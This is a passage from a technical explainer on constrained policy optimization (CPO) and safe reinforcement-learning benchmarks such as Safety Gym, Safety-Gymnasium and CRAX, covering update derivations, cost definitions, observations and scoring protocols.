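Each additional cost limit would add one more unknown. Achiam and colleagues used a single limit in their experiments, and for that case they derived the answer by hand. If TRPO's step already meets the limit, $\nu$ is zero and CPO takes the same step. If it does not, but some other step in the trust region does, setting the derivatives of the dual to zero gives

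$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/s}{2\delta - c^2/s}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{r + \lambda c}{s}.$$

In the example, $q = 1$, $r = 1$ and $s = 2$. This gives $\lambda = \sqrt{0.5/0.035} \approx 3.78$ and $\nu = (1 - 0.378)/2 \approx 0.311$. The step is $(1 - 0.311,\, -0.311)/3.78 \approx (0.182, -0.082)$. The multiplier $\nu$ is also the rate at which the surrogate return rises as the limit is loosened, so loosening the limit by 0.01 would add about 0.003 to the surrogate return.

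In the 2017 paper, the CPO update has the trust region $\frac{1}{2}x^THx \le \delta$, but Theorem 2, which gives the solution, omits the factor ½ and has $x^THx \le \delta$. Anyone implementing CPO from the paper must therefore replace $\delta$ with $2\delta$ in the theorem's solution. The theorem also minimizes instead of maximizing, which reverses the signs of $g$ and $r$. Achiam's 2021 thesis repeats the theorem in the same form. Without the change to $2\delta$, the example's step would be about $(0.137, -0.037)$, which meets the limit but is shorter than the trust region allows. The CPO code in OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, uses $2\delta$.

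### When the policy is over the limit

Before solving the dual, the algorithm must check whether the boundary crosses the trust region. The shortest step to the boundary satisfies $x^THx = c^2/s$, so the boundary crosses the trust region if $c^2/s < 2\delta$. In the example, it crosses when the excess is between about $-0.283$ and $+0.283$. The table gives the step for four values of the excess, with everything else unchanged.

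| Excess $c$ | Position of the trust region | Step | Change in surrogate return | Linearized excess after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | entirely under the limit | (0.2, 0) | +0.200 | −0.200 |
| −0.1 | partly under the limit | (0.182, −0.082) | +0.182 | 0 |
| +0.2 | partly under the limit | (0, −0.2) | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 | entirely over the limit | (−0.141, −0.141) | −0.141 | +0.217 |

At an excess of $+0.2$, the ordinary formula still works and brings the policy back to the limit without losing return. At $+0.5$, even the largest possible reduction in cost, about 0.283, is too small. The dual problem then has no solution, and CPO switches to a recovery step that ignores reward and reduces the linearized cost as far as the trust region allows:

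$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

In the example, the recovery step is $-\sqrt{0.04/2}\,(1, 1) \approx (-0.141, -0.141)$, which leaves an excess of about 0.217. If the gradients stayed the same, the next update could reach the limit with the ordinary formula. Achiam and colleagues justify the recovery direction as a limiting case. As the excess grows and the safe part of the trust region shrinks to a point, the ordinary step approaches the recovery step, so the update does not jump when CPO switches between them.

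Ignoring reward during recovery can waste earlier learning, so later algorithms try to avoid it. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes ACPO, a related algorithm whose recovery step also includes the gradient of the reward advantage. *CSPO* starts from the shortest step back to the linearized limit, measured by ordinary distance in parameter space. In the example that step is $(-0.25, -0.25)$, which lies outside CPO's trust region. CSPO aims to remove only a fraction of the excess, because removing all of it at once can be too aggressive when gradients are noisy. It adds this correction to the training objective as a penalty, so the policy keeps learning from reward while it recovers.

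### Conjugate gradients and the line search

The formulas above require $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$, but inverting $H$ is impractical for a neural network. The simulated humanoid's policy in the 2017 experiments had about 9,000 parameters, so $H$ would have had about 81 million entries. CPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method, as TRPO does. To find $H^{-1}g$, this method iteratively improves an estimate of the vector $v$ that satisfies $Hv = g$. Each iteration requires only the product of $H$ and a vector, which a program can compute by differentiating the KL divergence twice, without storing $H$. A second run with $b$ in place of $g$ gives $H^{-1}b$, and CPO then computes $q$, $r$ and $s$ by multiplication.

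The resulting step solves the simplified problem but may break the limits of the original one. A backtracking line search therefore starts with the full step, computes the surrogate cost and KL divergence on the sampled data without linearizing them, and shortens the step until both are within their limits.

Suppose the surrogate cost in the example also has a curved part, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, that the linear approximation misses. The full step $(0.182, -0.082)$ then ends 0.04 over the limit instead of on it. CPO multiplies the step by 0.8 after each failed attempt. The second attempt is still about 0.006 over the limit, but the third, at 64% of the original length, is about 0.020 under, so CPO accepts the step $(0.117, -0.053)$. Shortening the step reduces the expected gain in return by about a third.

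The 2017 paper gives little detail about the line search, so implementers had to settle some of the rules themselves. OmniSafe tries up to 20 lengths with a factor of 0.8 and accepts the first that passes three tests:

- The average KL divergence is within the trust region.
- The surrogate cost rises by no more than the remaining margin, or does not rise at all if the policy is already over the limit.
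- The surrogate return does not fall. The code drops this test when the policy is over the limit.

If all 20 line search attempts fail, CPO leaves the policy unchanged, as does ACPO. A policy over the cost limit can pass the line search while still exceeding the limit, which is unavoidable during recovery.

OmniSafe's cost test also mixes units. The code measures the excess as cost per episode but averages the surrogate over single steps, and its update function doesn't convert between them. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a rise of 0.1 in the per-step average corresponds to a rise of 10 in discounted cost. For a policy 10 under the limit, the test should reject any rise above 0.1 in the per-step average, but the code allows a rise of up to 10. The test will rarely reject an update when the policy is well under the limit, so results from this code may differ from those of the 2017 paper's algorithm.

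### Where errors enter

OmniSafe's documentation page *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, which describes a later algorithm, lists three sources of error in CPO: sampling, the linear and quadratic approximations, and conjugate gradients. The learned value function for cost is another source of error.

Sampling error matters most when unsafe events are rare. In the Ant-Gather task, where the ant collects apples and should avoid bombs, each update used 100,000 steps, or 200 full-length episodes, and the limit was 0.2 bombs per episode. A policy exactly at the limit would hit about 40 bombs in that data. If the hits were independent, the standard error would be about 6 bombs, or 16% of the limit, so a policy slightly over the limit could easily appear to be under it. The line search cannot correct this because it uses the same data.

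*CSPO* notes that the error in the linearized cost grows with the square of the step length, while the predicted change in cost grows in proportion to the length. Halving the step therefore halves the predicted change but cuts the error to about a quarter, which is why a backtracking line search can correct a linearization error. An inaccurate conjugate-gradient solution is harder to correct because the line search can shorten a step but cannot change its direction.

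The cost value function enters through the advantages. CPO estimates them with generalized advantage estimation, a method that combines observed costs with predictions from a value network:

$$\hat{A}^C_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda_C)^l\left(c_{t+l} + \gamma V_C(s_{t+l+1}) - V_C(s_{t+l})\right).$$

The setting $\lambda_C$, between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead the estimate relies on observed costs. At $\lambda_C = 1$, the estimate uses all later costs in the episode, which makes it noisy. At $\lambda_C = 0.5$, the weight on observed costs falls to about 3% after five steps, so costs further ahead affect the estimate almost only through the network's predictions. If the network fails to predict a danger, $b$ will not point away from it.

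Achiam and colleagues tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1. The point robot did equally well with all three, but 1 produced the oversized cost gradients in the ant and humanoid tasks. For those tasks they chose 0.5, and 0.92 worked almost as well. The two-parameter case shows how too large a gradient can be unsafe. If the excess is $+0.2$ and the algorithm estimates $b$ as $(2, 2)$ when it is really $(1, 1)$, it overestimates how much each step reduces cost. It therefore takes the step $(0.082, -0.182)$, which removes only half the excess.

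### A safety margin from predicted failures

To allow for these errors, Achiam and colleagues trained CPO on a higher cost than the one they wanted to limit:

$$C^+(s,a,s') = C(s,a,s') + \kappa\,P(\text{unsafe state within } T \text{ steps}).$$

Cost shaping adds to the original cost the estimated probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed time horizon. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units estimates this probability from the current state, and the algorithm retrains it at every update on the latest episodes. An ant running towards the edge of the safe zone therefore starts to incur cost before it crosses, while the original cost is still zero.

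The added term is never negative, so the shaped cost is at least as high as the original cost. A policy that meets the limit on shaped cost therefore also meets it on the original cost, even if the predictor is poor. But a poor predictor can make the margin too small to cover CPO's errors, or so large that it rules out safe, useful policies.

The size of the margin depends heavily on $T$ and $\kappa$. Each unsafe event lies within the next $T$ steps at about $T$ earlier time steps, so if the predictor is accurate and unsafe events are far apart, the predicted probabilities add up to about $T$ per event on average. Ignoring discounting, an isolated unsafe step therefore has a shaped cost of about $1 + \kappa T$. In Ant-Circle, where $T = 20$ and $\kappa = 1$, this raises the cost from 1 to 21. With the same settings in Ant-Gather, the limit of 0.2 would have allowed only about one bomb per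 100 episodes. Achiam and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.01 there, which reduces the shaped cost of a bomb to about 1.2 and allows one bomb every six episodes.

### The Circle and Gather experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks with three simulated robots: a point mass with 2 control inputs, an ant with 8, and a simple humanoid with 10. They ran every combination except the humanoid on the Gather task.

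In Circle, a robot at position $(x, y)$ with velocity $v$ receives the reward

$$R = \frac{v \cdot (-y, x)}{1 + \left|\sqrt{x^2 + y^2} - \rho\right|}$$

and a cost of 1 at every step with $|x| > x_{\lim}$. The reward is highest for running fast around a circle of radius $\rho$. For the ant, $\rho$ is 10 and $x_{\lim}$ is 3, so the safe zone is a strip 6 units wide across a circle 20 units wide. The strip has no walls, and the robot can learn where it ends only from the costs.

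In Gather, the agent receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and a cost of 1 for each bomb. The point robot's map has two apples and eight bombs, and the ant's has eight of each. The ant also loses 10 in reward if it falls over, which ends the episode.

| Task | Steps per update | Episode length | Cost limit | $T$ | $\kappa$ | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50,000 | 50–65 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
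| Ant-Circle | 100,000 | 500 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 50,000 | 15 | 0.1 | no shaping | no shaping | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 100,000 | 500 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.01 | 10 |

TRPO, trained on reward alone, learned policies that exceeded the cost limit in these tasks. This check was useful because if the highest-reward behaviour were already safe, the tasks could not be used to test whether CPO's constraint had any effect.

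Achiam and colleagues mainly compared CPO with the primal-dual method, which carries its multiplier $\nu$ over from one update to the next. They gave it the same trust region, line search and other settings. Its step also has the direction $H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$, so the two methods differ only in how they choose $\nu$. In the two-parameter case, a primal-dual method with $\nu = 0.311$ would take the same step as CPO. Starting from $\nu = 0$, it would take TRPO's step and end up 0.1 over the limit. At that excess, the experiments' multiplier step size of 0.01 would raise $\nu$ by only 0.001 per update. Costs in the experiments were much larger, so the multiplier moved faster.

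CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in all five tasks, and its return was no worse than the primal-dual method's. The primal-dual method usually ended with a policy that met the limit, but it often overshot or overcorrected during training, as in the Ant-Circle spike. Achiam and colleagues tried step sizes of 0.001 and 0.01 for its multiplier and reported results for 0.01, which worked better. Trying two values makes the comparison fairer than using a single untuned one, but two are too few to show how well the primal-dual method could have done.

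The cost curves in this comparison show the shaped cost for every task except Point-Gather. When a shaped-cost curve settles at the limit, the original cost is below the limit, by an amount that can't be read from the curve. The curves are also averages over training runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit even when the average was at it.

For the two ant tasks, Achiam and colleagues also plotted the original cost with and without shaping. CPO came close to meeting the limit without shaping, so the low costs in these tasks were mainly due to the CPO update. Shaping brought the policies closer to meeting the limit and made up for almost all of CPO's approximation errors. The paper has no such comparison for the humanoid, which had the most parameters and the fewest full-length episodes per update.

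Achiam later became more cautious about the comparison. The 2017 paper argued that starting the primal-dual method with a high multiplier is not adequate in general, because the agent may learn a new behaviour after the multiplier falls. In his thesis, he wrote only that it may not be adequate. He still saw an advantage for CPO in these experiments but called the story complicated because CPO had since done worse than Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym.

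## How Safety Gym builds a task and charges a cost

Each of the 2017 tasks has one kind of danger, either a boundary (Circle) or bombs (Gather). Safety Gym combines five kinds of unsafe object with three robots and three tasks, and rearranges the layout at the start of every episode. It assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe step but sets no limit on the total. Later benchmarks kept many of the task names but changed the robots, layouts or costs, so "Point Goal" scores from different benchmarks may not be comparable.

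### Robots and tasks

Safety Gym runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and comes with three robots. Point moves in a plane and has one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels and a free-rolling wheel at the back, so even driving straight requires both controls. Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo so that random actions should keep it upright and move it around, which gives an untrained policy a chance to come across goals and dangers.

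All controls take values from −1 to 1. Ray and colleagues set the underlying scales partly by hand and warned that their choices may not be the best. The scales matter most for algorithms that replace a dangerous action with the nearest safe one, because scaling determines which safe action is nearest.

In the Goal task, the robot has to enter a green circle, which then jumps to a new random position while everything else stays in place. In Button, the robot has to press whichever of several fixed buttons is highlighted, and then another one is highlighted. In Push, the robot has to push a box into the goal circle. Reaching a goal does not end the episode, so a good policy reaches many goals in 1,000 steps.

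If the robot earned reward only at the goal, it could go a long time without any reward early in training. The benchmark environments therefore use a dense reward, which also pays for progress. In the released code, the reward for Goal and Button is

$$r_t = (D_{t-1} - D_t) + \mathbf{1}[\text{goal reached at step } t],$$

where $D_t$ is the distance from the robot to the current goal. Push has two distance terms, one for the robot approaching the box and one for the box approaching the goal.

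The distance terms add up to how much closer the robot gets to the goal, whatever route it takes. Suppose a goal is 2 units away and counts as reached at a distance of 0.3. The robot earns 1.7 for the approach and 1 for reaching the goal, or 2.7 in total, even if it makes a detour. A detour lowers the return only because it takes longer. If the direct route takes 50 steps and the detour 70, the robot can reach 20 goals per episode by the direct route, for a return of 54, but only 14 by the detour, for a return of about 38.

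Reward and safety conflict when direct routes cross danger zones. If each direct trip spends 5 steps in a danger zone, 20 direct trips incur a total cost of 100. Under a limit of 25, the robot can make five direct trips, which leaves 750 steps for ten detours. It then reaches 15 goals, for a return of about 40. The best policy under the limit uses its full allowance of unsafe steps, because avoiding every danger zone would lower its return.

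### Unsafe elements, levels and layouts

The five kinds of unsafe element differ in how they behave physically.

| Element | Physical behaviour | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | a circle on the ground that the robot can drive through | entering it |
| Vase | a small block that moves when hit | touching or moving it |
| Pillar | a rigid, fixed obstacle | touching it |
| Wrong button | a fixed button that is not the current goal | pressing it |
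| Gremlin | an object that moves around quickly | touching it |

These differences affect how much an algorithm depends on the cost signal. A pillar blocks the robot, so even a policy trained on reward alone has a reason to drive around it. A hazard has no physical effect, so only the cost makes a shortcut through it worse than a detour. Buttons pose another problem because the same button can be the goal at one moment and a danger at the next.

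Each combination of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some, and level 2 is densely filled with them. Levels 1 and 2 make up the 18 constrained environments. The nine level 0 environments let researchers check that an algorithm can learn the task at all. Each environment's name gives its robot, task and level, as in PointGoal1. OpenAI's release post mentions only two levels, presumably because it leaves out level 0.

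Goal uses hazards and vases, Push uses hazards and pillars, and Button uses hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons. At level 1, the single vase in Goal and the single pillar in Push carry no penalty, so a robot could hit the vase in every episode of PointGoal1 and still finish with a cost of zero. At level 2, vases and pillars incur costs.

Such exceptions are possible because Safety Gym has separate settings for whether an object is present and whether it carries a penalty. The README example that Ecosyste.ms reproduces places Car in a Push task with four hazards and four vases, but penalizes only the hazards. Researchers can use these settings to build environments that are not in the benchmark.

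The random layouts are meant to prevent a policy from memorizing one safe path. Ray and colleagues were concerned that earlier benchmarks, such as Atari games, required little or no generalization. But they did not divide the layouts into training and test sets, so a Safety Gym score measures how a policy performs on new layouts like those in training, not on different kinds, such as much denser ones.

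Random layouts also make the cost harder to estimate. Hazards may lie between the robot and most of its goals in one episode and may all be out of the way in another, so the same policy can have very different costs. This variation adds to the sampling error in CPO's updates.

### How unsafe steps add up

At each step, the environment returns the observation and reward as usual and puts the costs in a separate record, so an ordinary algorithm such as PPO can ignore them and run unchanged. The record has one entry for each kind of cost and one for the aggregate. ALF, an open-source reinforcement-learning library that supports Safety Gym, lists seven kinds of cost: one each for hazards, pillars, buttons and gremlins, and three for vases (contact, displacement and velocity).

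Safety Gym can compute the aggregate as a sum or as an indicator. A comment in ALF's code calls it the summed cost, but the benchmark environments use the indicator:

$$c_t = \mathbf{1}\left[\sum_k c_t^{(k)} > 0\right],$$

where $c_t^{(k)}$ is the cost of kind $k$ at step $t$. The total for an episode therefore counts unsafe steps and not separate accidents, as three possible episodes show.

| Episode | Sum of the separate costs | Indicator cost | Compared with a limit of 25 |
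|---|---|---|---|
| One slow crossing of a hazard, lasting 30 steps | 30 | 30 | over |
| 25 separate contacts with pillars, lasting one step each | 25 | 25 | at the limit |
| 20 steps inside a hazard while also touching a pillar | 40 | 20 | under |

The first robot exceeds the limit with one mistake, while the second makes 25 mistakes and stays within it. The first robot's policy could still be feasible, since the limit applies to the average cost over episodes. The third robot is in two kinds of danger for 20 steps, but each of those steps counts only once.

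Because the cost is counted per step, a robot that crosses the same hazard twice as fast has half the cost, 15 instead of 30, although driving faster through a dangerous area may be no safer in reality. In the released code, the robot is inside a hazard only when its centre is inside the circle, so part of its body can overlap the edge without any cost.

Vases are slightly different because one of their costs depends on movement. A vase that slides after the robot hits it can keep incurring a cost of 1 per step until it stops. A hard knock may therefore lead to a higher total cost than a light touch, but only because the vase slides for longer.

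Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who introduced Safety Gym's successor in *Safety-Gymnasium*, object that the indicator discards useful information. They argue that the cost of hitting a vase should depend on how fast the collision sets it moving. They also point out that when several constraints are broken at once, an algorithm trained on the aggregate cannot learn from each of them separately.

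The objection is right about learning. A robot deep inside a hazard gets the same cost as one near the edge, so the cost gives no hint about which way is out. But a graded cost would be harder to interpret. A cost of 25 under the indicator always means 25 unsafe steps, while under a graded cost it could mean a few serious collisions or many minor ones. Designers would also have to decide how many light touches are as bad as one hard collision. The indicator avoids this decision by crudely weighting all unsafe steps equally.

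The separate entries partly address the second objection, because an algorithm can use them instead of the aggregate. Ray and colleagues deliberately left the choice of constraint and limit to the user, who could, for example, set a strict limit on contact with gremlins and a looser one on hazards. The researchers' experiments used only the aggregate, so the usual Safety Gym scores do not measure how well algorithms handle several limits at once.

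### What the robot observes

In state-based learning on Safety Gym, the policy receives a vector of sensor readings, some of which describe the robot itself. For Point, Ji and colleagues list 12 numbers, three each from an accelerometer, a velocity sensor, a gyroscope and a magnetometer. Car has 24, because its sensors also measure the orientation and rotation of its rear wheel. Doggo also needs joint sensors to control its legs.

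Other readings describe the surroundings through simulated lidar. Safety Gym's default version, which Ray and colleagues call pseudo-lidar, takes object positions directly from the simulator, whereas real lidar measures how long light takes to return from a surface. Pseudo-lidar divides the full circle around the robot into equal sectors, with a separate set for each type of object. The Safety-Gymnasium documentation gives 16 sectors per type, a range of 3 units and readings between 0 and 1. At level 1 of Goal, the robot has one set for the goal, one for hazards and one for vases, so Point receives $12 + 3 \times 16 = 60$ numbers.

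Each reading measures how close an object is. In the released Safety Gym code, an object at distance $D$ gives a reading of $1 - D/3$, or 0 if it is more than 3 units away. For example, an object 0.6 units away gives a reading of 0.8. If a sector contains several objects of the same type, the reading is for the nearest one. The code also spreads part of each reading into the neighbouring sectors, so the values change smoothly as the robot turns.

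This makes perception much easier than it would be for a real robot. Each type of object has its own readings, so the policy does not have to distinguish hazards from goals. The readings also include objects behind the robot and a hazard hidden behind a pillar, since one type of object does not block the readings of another.

With 16 lidar sectors, each covers 22.5 degrees, so two hazards in the same direction can look like one. The lidar measures distance to an object's centre, so the policy has to learn how far the object extends. A single reading also does not show whether a gremlin is moving toward the robot or away from it. The sensor vector is therefore not the full state that CPO's theorem assumes, because the next observation can depend on motion that the current one does not include.

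Safety Gym also has an optional "natural" lidar that traces rays through the simulated scene. Ji and colleagues found that it failed to detect low-lying objects. The benchmark uses pseudo-lidar by default, so this fault should not affect standard results.

For pixel-based learning, the released code can add an image from a camera mounted on the robot, by default 60 pixels wide and 40 pixels high. Unlike the lidar readings, the image shows the shape and visible edges of objects, but only those in front of the robot and not hidden behind something else. The policy must learn to recognize hazards and goals by their appearance, and at this resolution a small, distant object fills only a few pixels. A single image, like a single lidar reading, does not show how fast a gremlin is moving.

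### What Safety-Gymnasium changed

Several later benchmarks follow Safety Gym's design. Gronauer (2022) built Bullet-Safety-Gym, a set of 16 environments on the free PyBullet physics engine. GUARD, the 2023 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, offers a wider choice of robots, tasks and constraints. Safety-Gymnasium, which a team at Peking University released in 2023, is the most direct successor.

Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium partly because Safety Gym controls MuJoCo through mujoco-py, a package whose developers stopped updating it after 2021. Safety-Gymnasium uses MuJoCo's own supported interface, which is easier to install and, according to Ji and colleagues, renders images twice as fast on an ordinary processor. The new interface does not change how the tasks are defined, so old scores could in principle apply to the new version. However, Ji and colleagues did not test this by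 running the same algorithm on both versions, and different releases of a physics engine can simulate contacts slightly differently.

The reason not to reuse old scores is stronger for Point and Car, because Ji and colleagues adjusted the physical parameters of both robots to stop them oscillating excessively. A policy for PointGoal1 therefore controls a different robot in Safety-Gymnasium than in Safety Gym, and a higher return may reflect the change to the robot instead of a better algorithm. Ji and colleagues report no such change to Doggo, so its old scores are more likely to be comparable, though this is not certain.

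Safety-Gymnasium also adds two robots, Racecar and Ant, which have no earlier scores for comparison. Racecar has one control for rear-wheel speed and another for front-wheel steering angle, so it cannot turn on the spot. Ant has four legs and eight controls.

The new Velocity tasks have no obstacles. A robot earns reward by running forwards and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. Ji and colleagues describe the cost as the robot's speed in their main text, but in their appendix they define it as 1 on every step above the limit and 0 otherwise. Their results fit the appendix definition, because PPO, which does not take the cost into account, had a cost of 944 with Ant and 960 with a humanoid, just under the maximum of 1,000 that this definition gives for a 1,000-step episode. These tasks test a much simpler kind of safety than navigation does, because the robot can reduce the cost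 at any time by slowing down.

The Circle task uses the same reward and cost formulas as the 2017 task. Safety Gym included a version only for debugging, while Safety-Gymnasium makes it part of the benchmark. CPO's 2017 scores are not comparable with scores on the benchmark because the benchmark uses other robots and an undiscounted cost limit of 25, whereas Achiam and colleagues used a discounted limit of 5 or 10 and trained most of their policies on a shaped cost.

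For pixel-based learning, Ji and colleagues replaced Safety Gym's plain geometric shapes with more realistic scenes. In three of the new tasks, a robot on a construction site has to operate machines, dock at marked places or move a box. At the higher levels, it must also avoid restricted areas, fuel drums, exhaust fans or other robots, depending on the task. Two more tasks take place on racetracks, where the dangers include grass, barriers and roadside objects. The camera can return colour images or RGB-D images, which add the distance to each visible point. Scores from Safety Gym's images do not apply to these scenes, and scores from RGB-D images are not comparable with scores from colour images, because a policy given only colour has to infer distance.

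Safety-Gymnasium also goes beyond single robots moving on a floor, with tasks that have no counterpart in Safety Gym. In some, several policies each control part of one body, such as the front or back legs of Ant. In others, two robotic hands throw and catch an object, with a cost of 1 whenever certain joints of a forefinger leave their permitted range.

Comparing costs between versions also requires checking whether each environment adds the separate costs or uses the indicator. The third episode in the table above has a cost of 40 with addition and 20 with the indicator, so the same behaviour would exceed a limit of 25 in one environment but not in the other.

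### CRAX and faster simulation

Safety Gym and most of Safety-Gymnasium simulate physics on the CPU. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs both the simulation and the training on a GPU, which can simulate thousands of copies of an environment at once. It uses MJX, a version of MuJoCo for such hardware.

The CRAX paper compares simulation speed on three tasks that exist in both benchmarks. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few parallel copies of the environment, but it levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, and running more than 256 copies exhausted the machine's memory. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second with a humanoid in the Velocity task and about a million in Point Goal and Ant Velocity. Its peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium, somewhat below the "up to 200x" in the paper's abstract.

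A standard CRAX training run of 500 million steps takes about eight minutes to simulate at a million steps per second, compared with about seven hours at 20,000. This speed allowed Tomilin and colleagues to train each algorithm 20 times on each of the eight easiest tasks. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean score. It narrowed to ±40% with three runs and ±22% with five. Small differences between algorithms trained only a few times may therefore be due to chance.

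CRAX has eight tasks, each with levels 1 to 3. Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity come from Safety-Gymnasium, and the other four are new:

- **Height:** a humanoid has to move forwards while staying below a height limit, as if under a low ceiling.
- **Lift:** a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping certain feet off the ground.
- **Pathway:** a walking robot has to place its feet between hazards.
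- **Reach:** a robotic arm has to reach a target without passing over hazards.

Even the navigation tasks CRAX inherited differ from those in Safety-Gymnasium. Level 1 of Point Goal has 12 hazards in CRAX and 8 in Safety-Gymnasium. Higher levels add solid hazards that block the robot, and in levels 2 and 3 of Push the goal moves. Tomilin and colleagues made these tasks harder because faster simulation allows longer training, and they warn that scores on Point Goal and Point Push are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium scores. Circle also has different boundaries and, at higher levels, more hazards, so the same caution applies to its scores.

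The cost function has changed too. For a round hazard that the robot can drive through, CRAX charges

$$c_t = w\,\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D_t}{\rho}\right),$$

where $D_t$ is the robot's distance from the hazard's centre, $\rho$ is the hazard's radius and $w$ is a weight. The cost rises from zero at the edge to $w$ at the centre, which gives the policy the information about depth that Safety Gym's indicator discards. If $w = 1$, a 30-step crossing through the centre at constant speed costs about 15 instead of 30. It would then meet a limit of 25 that it breaks in Safety Gym. CRAX also adds the costs of different hazards, so a single step can cost more than 1.

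CRAX keeps the cost limit of 25 for every task, but its episodes range from 200 steps in Reach to 2,000 in Push, Pathway and Velocity. In Velocity, each step above the speed limit adds a cost of 1 by default, so the agent reaches the limit after speeding for 1.25% of an episode's steps. In a 1,000-step Safety-Gymnasium episode, the figure is 2.5%, so the same limit is stricter in CRAX's Velocity task.

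Tomilin and colleagues tested one inherited task, Ant Velocity, by training a Lagrangian version of PPO on it in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, with ten runs of two million steps each. For this comparison, they set the episode length in CRAX to 1,000 steps and turned off its usual reward scaling. In both benchmarks, the return reached close to 3,000 and costs oscillated around the limit. CRAX levelled off after about 1 million steps, compared with 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and exceeded the limit by less during training. The two setups used different implementations of PPO and simulated contacts differently, so it is unclear which difference caused the faster learning. The result supports comparing final scores on this task under matched settings, but not learning speed or cost during training.

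Besides sensor readings, CRAX offers 64 by 64 pixel colour images from two viewpoints. An egocentric camera sits on the robot, as in Safety Gym. An allocentric camera shows the robot from outside, from a position that varies by task. In Point Goal it follows the robot from above at an angle, while in Point Circle it stays fixed over the arena. The outside view can show dangers behind the robot that an egocentric camera would miss, but the policy first has to locate the robot in the image. Scores from the two cameras are therefore not interchangeable, even when the task, level and resolution are the same.

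## The scoring rules and the 2019 results

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym with rules for scoring algorithms and results for five algorithms. CPO exceeded the cost limit in nearly every environment, while two Lagrangian methods roughly met it. In the 2017 experiments, CPO had been the more reliable method. The reversal has several plausible explanations, which researchers have only partly tested.

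### Three measures of a training run

The protocol tracks the average return per episode, the average total cost per episode and the cost rate. At the end of training, return and episode cost describe the final policy. The cost rate describes the whole training run:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{all cost incurred during training}}{\text{all training steps}}.$$

With Safety Gym's indicator cost, the cost rate is the fraction of training steps that were unsafe. If an agent takes 10 million steps and 300,000 of them are unsafe, its cost rate is 0.03.

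In 2019, researchers had no agreed measure of safety during training. Some, including Achiam and colleagues, had compared cost curves by eye and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes. Others had counted how often an agent entered an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues favoured counting and wanted the count to cover everything the agent did during training, not only its behaviour in separate tests.

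Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected their choice of cost rate to be controversial, because total cost and the amount of cost above the limit are obvious alternatives. But total cost grows with the length of training, which makes runs of different lengths hard to compare. Counting only the excess ignores harm below the limit. With a limit of 25, an agent with a cost of 24 in every episode would look as safe as one with a cost of 0. The cost rate is also easy to compare with the limit, because multiplying it by the episode length gives the average cost per training episode. For a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the average training episode meets the limit if the cost rate is at most 0.025.

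Ray and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses of the cost rate. An agent whose cost swings between 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25, although the swings are clearly worse. A long run can also average away early harm. Suppose an agent has a cost of 100 per episode for its first million steps and 10 per episode after that. After 2 million steps its cost rate is 0.055, more than twice the threshold. After 10 million steps the rate is 0.019, which is below the threshold, even though the number of unsafe steps has risen from 110,000 to 190,000.

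The cost rate also ignores whether unsafe steps come one at a time or in long stretches. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) therefore proposed measuring the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. They take the worst episode in each batch of training data and average over batches. In their illustration, two paths have similar total costs, but the longest unsafe stretch is 8 steps on one and 3 on the other.

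### How the protocol ranks agents

Any agent that meets the cost limit ranks above any agent that exceeds it. When two agents meet the limit after equally long training, one dominates the other if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. Four invented agents show how this works with a limit of 25.

| Agent | Final return | Final episode cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
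| A | 20 | 24 | 0.030 |
| B | 15 | 10 | 0.030 |
| C | 12 | 22 | 0.020 |
| D | 40 | 26 | 0.028 |

A dominates B, even though B's final policy has less than half the cost of A's, because a final cost further below the limit does not improve the ranking. The rule does not rank A against C, since A has the higher return and C has the lower cost rate. All three rank above D because D exceeds the limit by one unsafe step per episode, even though its return is twice A's.

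The sharp cutoff fits the idea that a limit marks the point where a system is safe enough, but a difference of one step can easily be due to chance. Ray and colleagues presented the rule as one of several reasonable choices. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses a stricter test on Safety-Gymnasium, setting the limit to 0 for every baseline algorithm. Its goal is almost-sure safety, meaning that unsafe events have probability zero. It also reports a safety probability for each method and picks out the best return only among methods with a probability of at least 50%.

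### Normalized scores

Returns and costs differ widely between environments, so Ray and colleagues rescale them before averaging. Their reference in each environment is the final result of their own PPO agent, which they trained on reward alone. The normalized return, violation and cost rate are

$$\bar{J}_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar{M}_c = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\; J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d)}, \qquad \bar{\rho}_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}}.$$

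Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the average undiscounted return and cost per episode, and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero.

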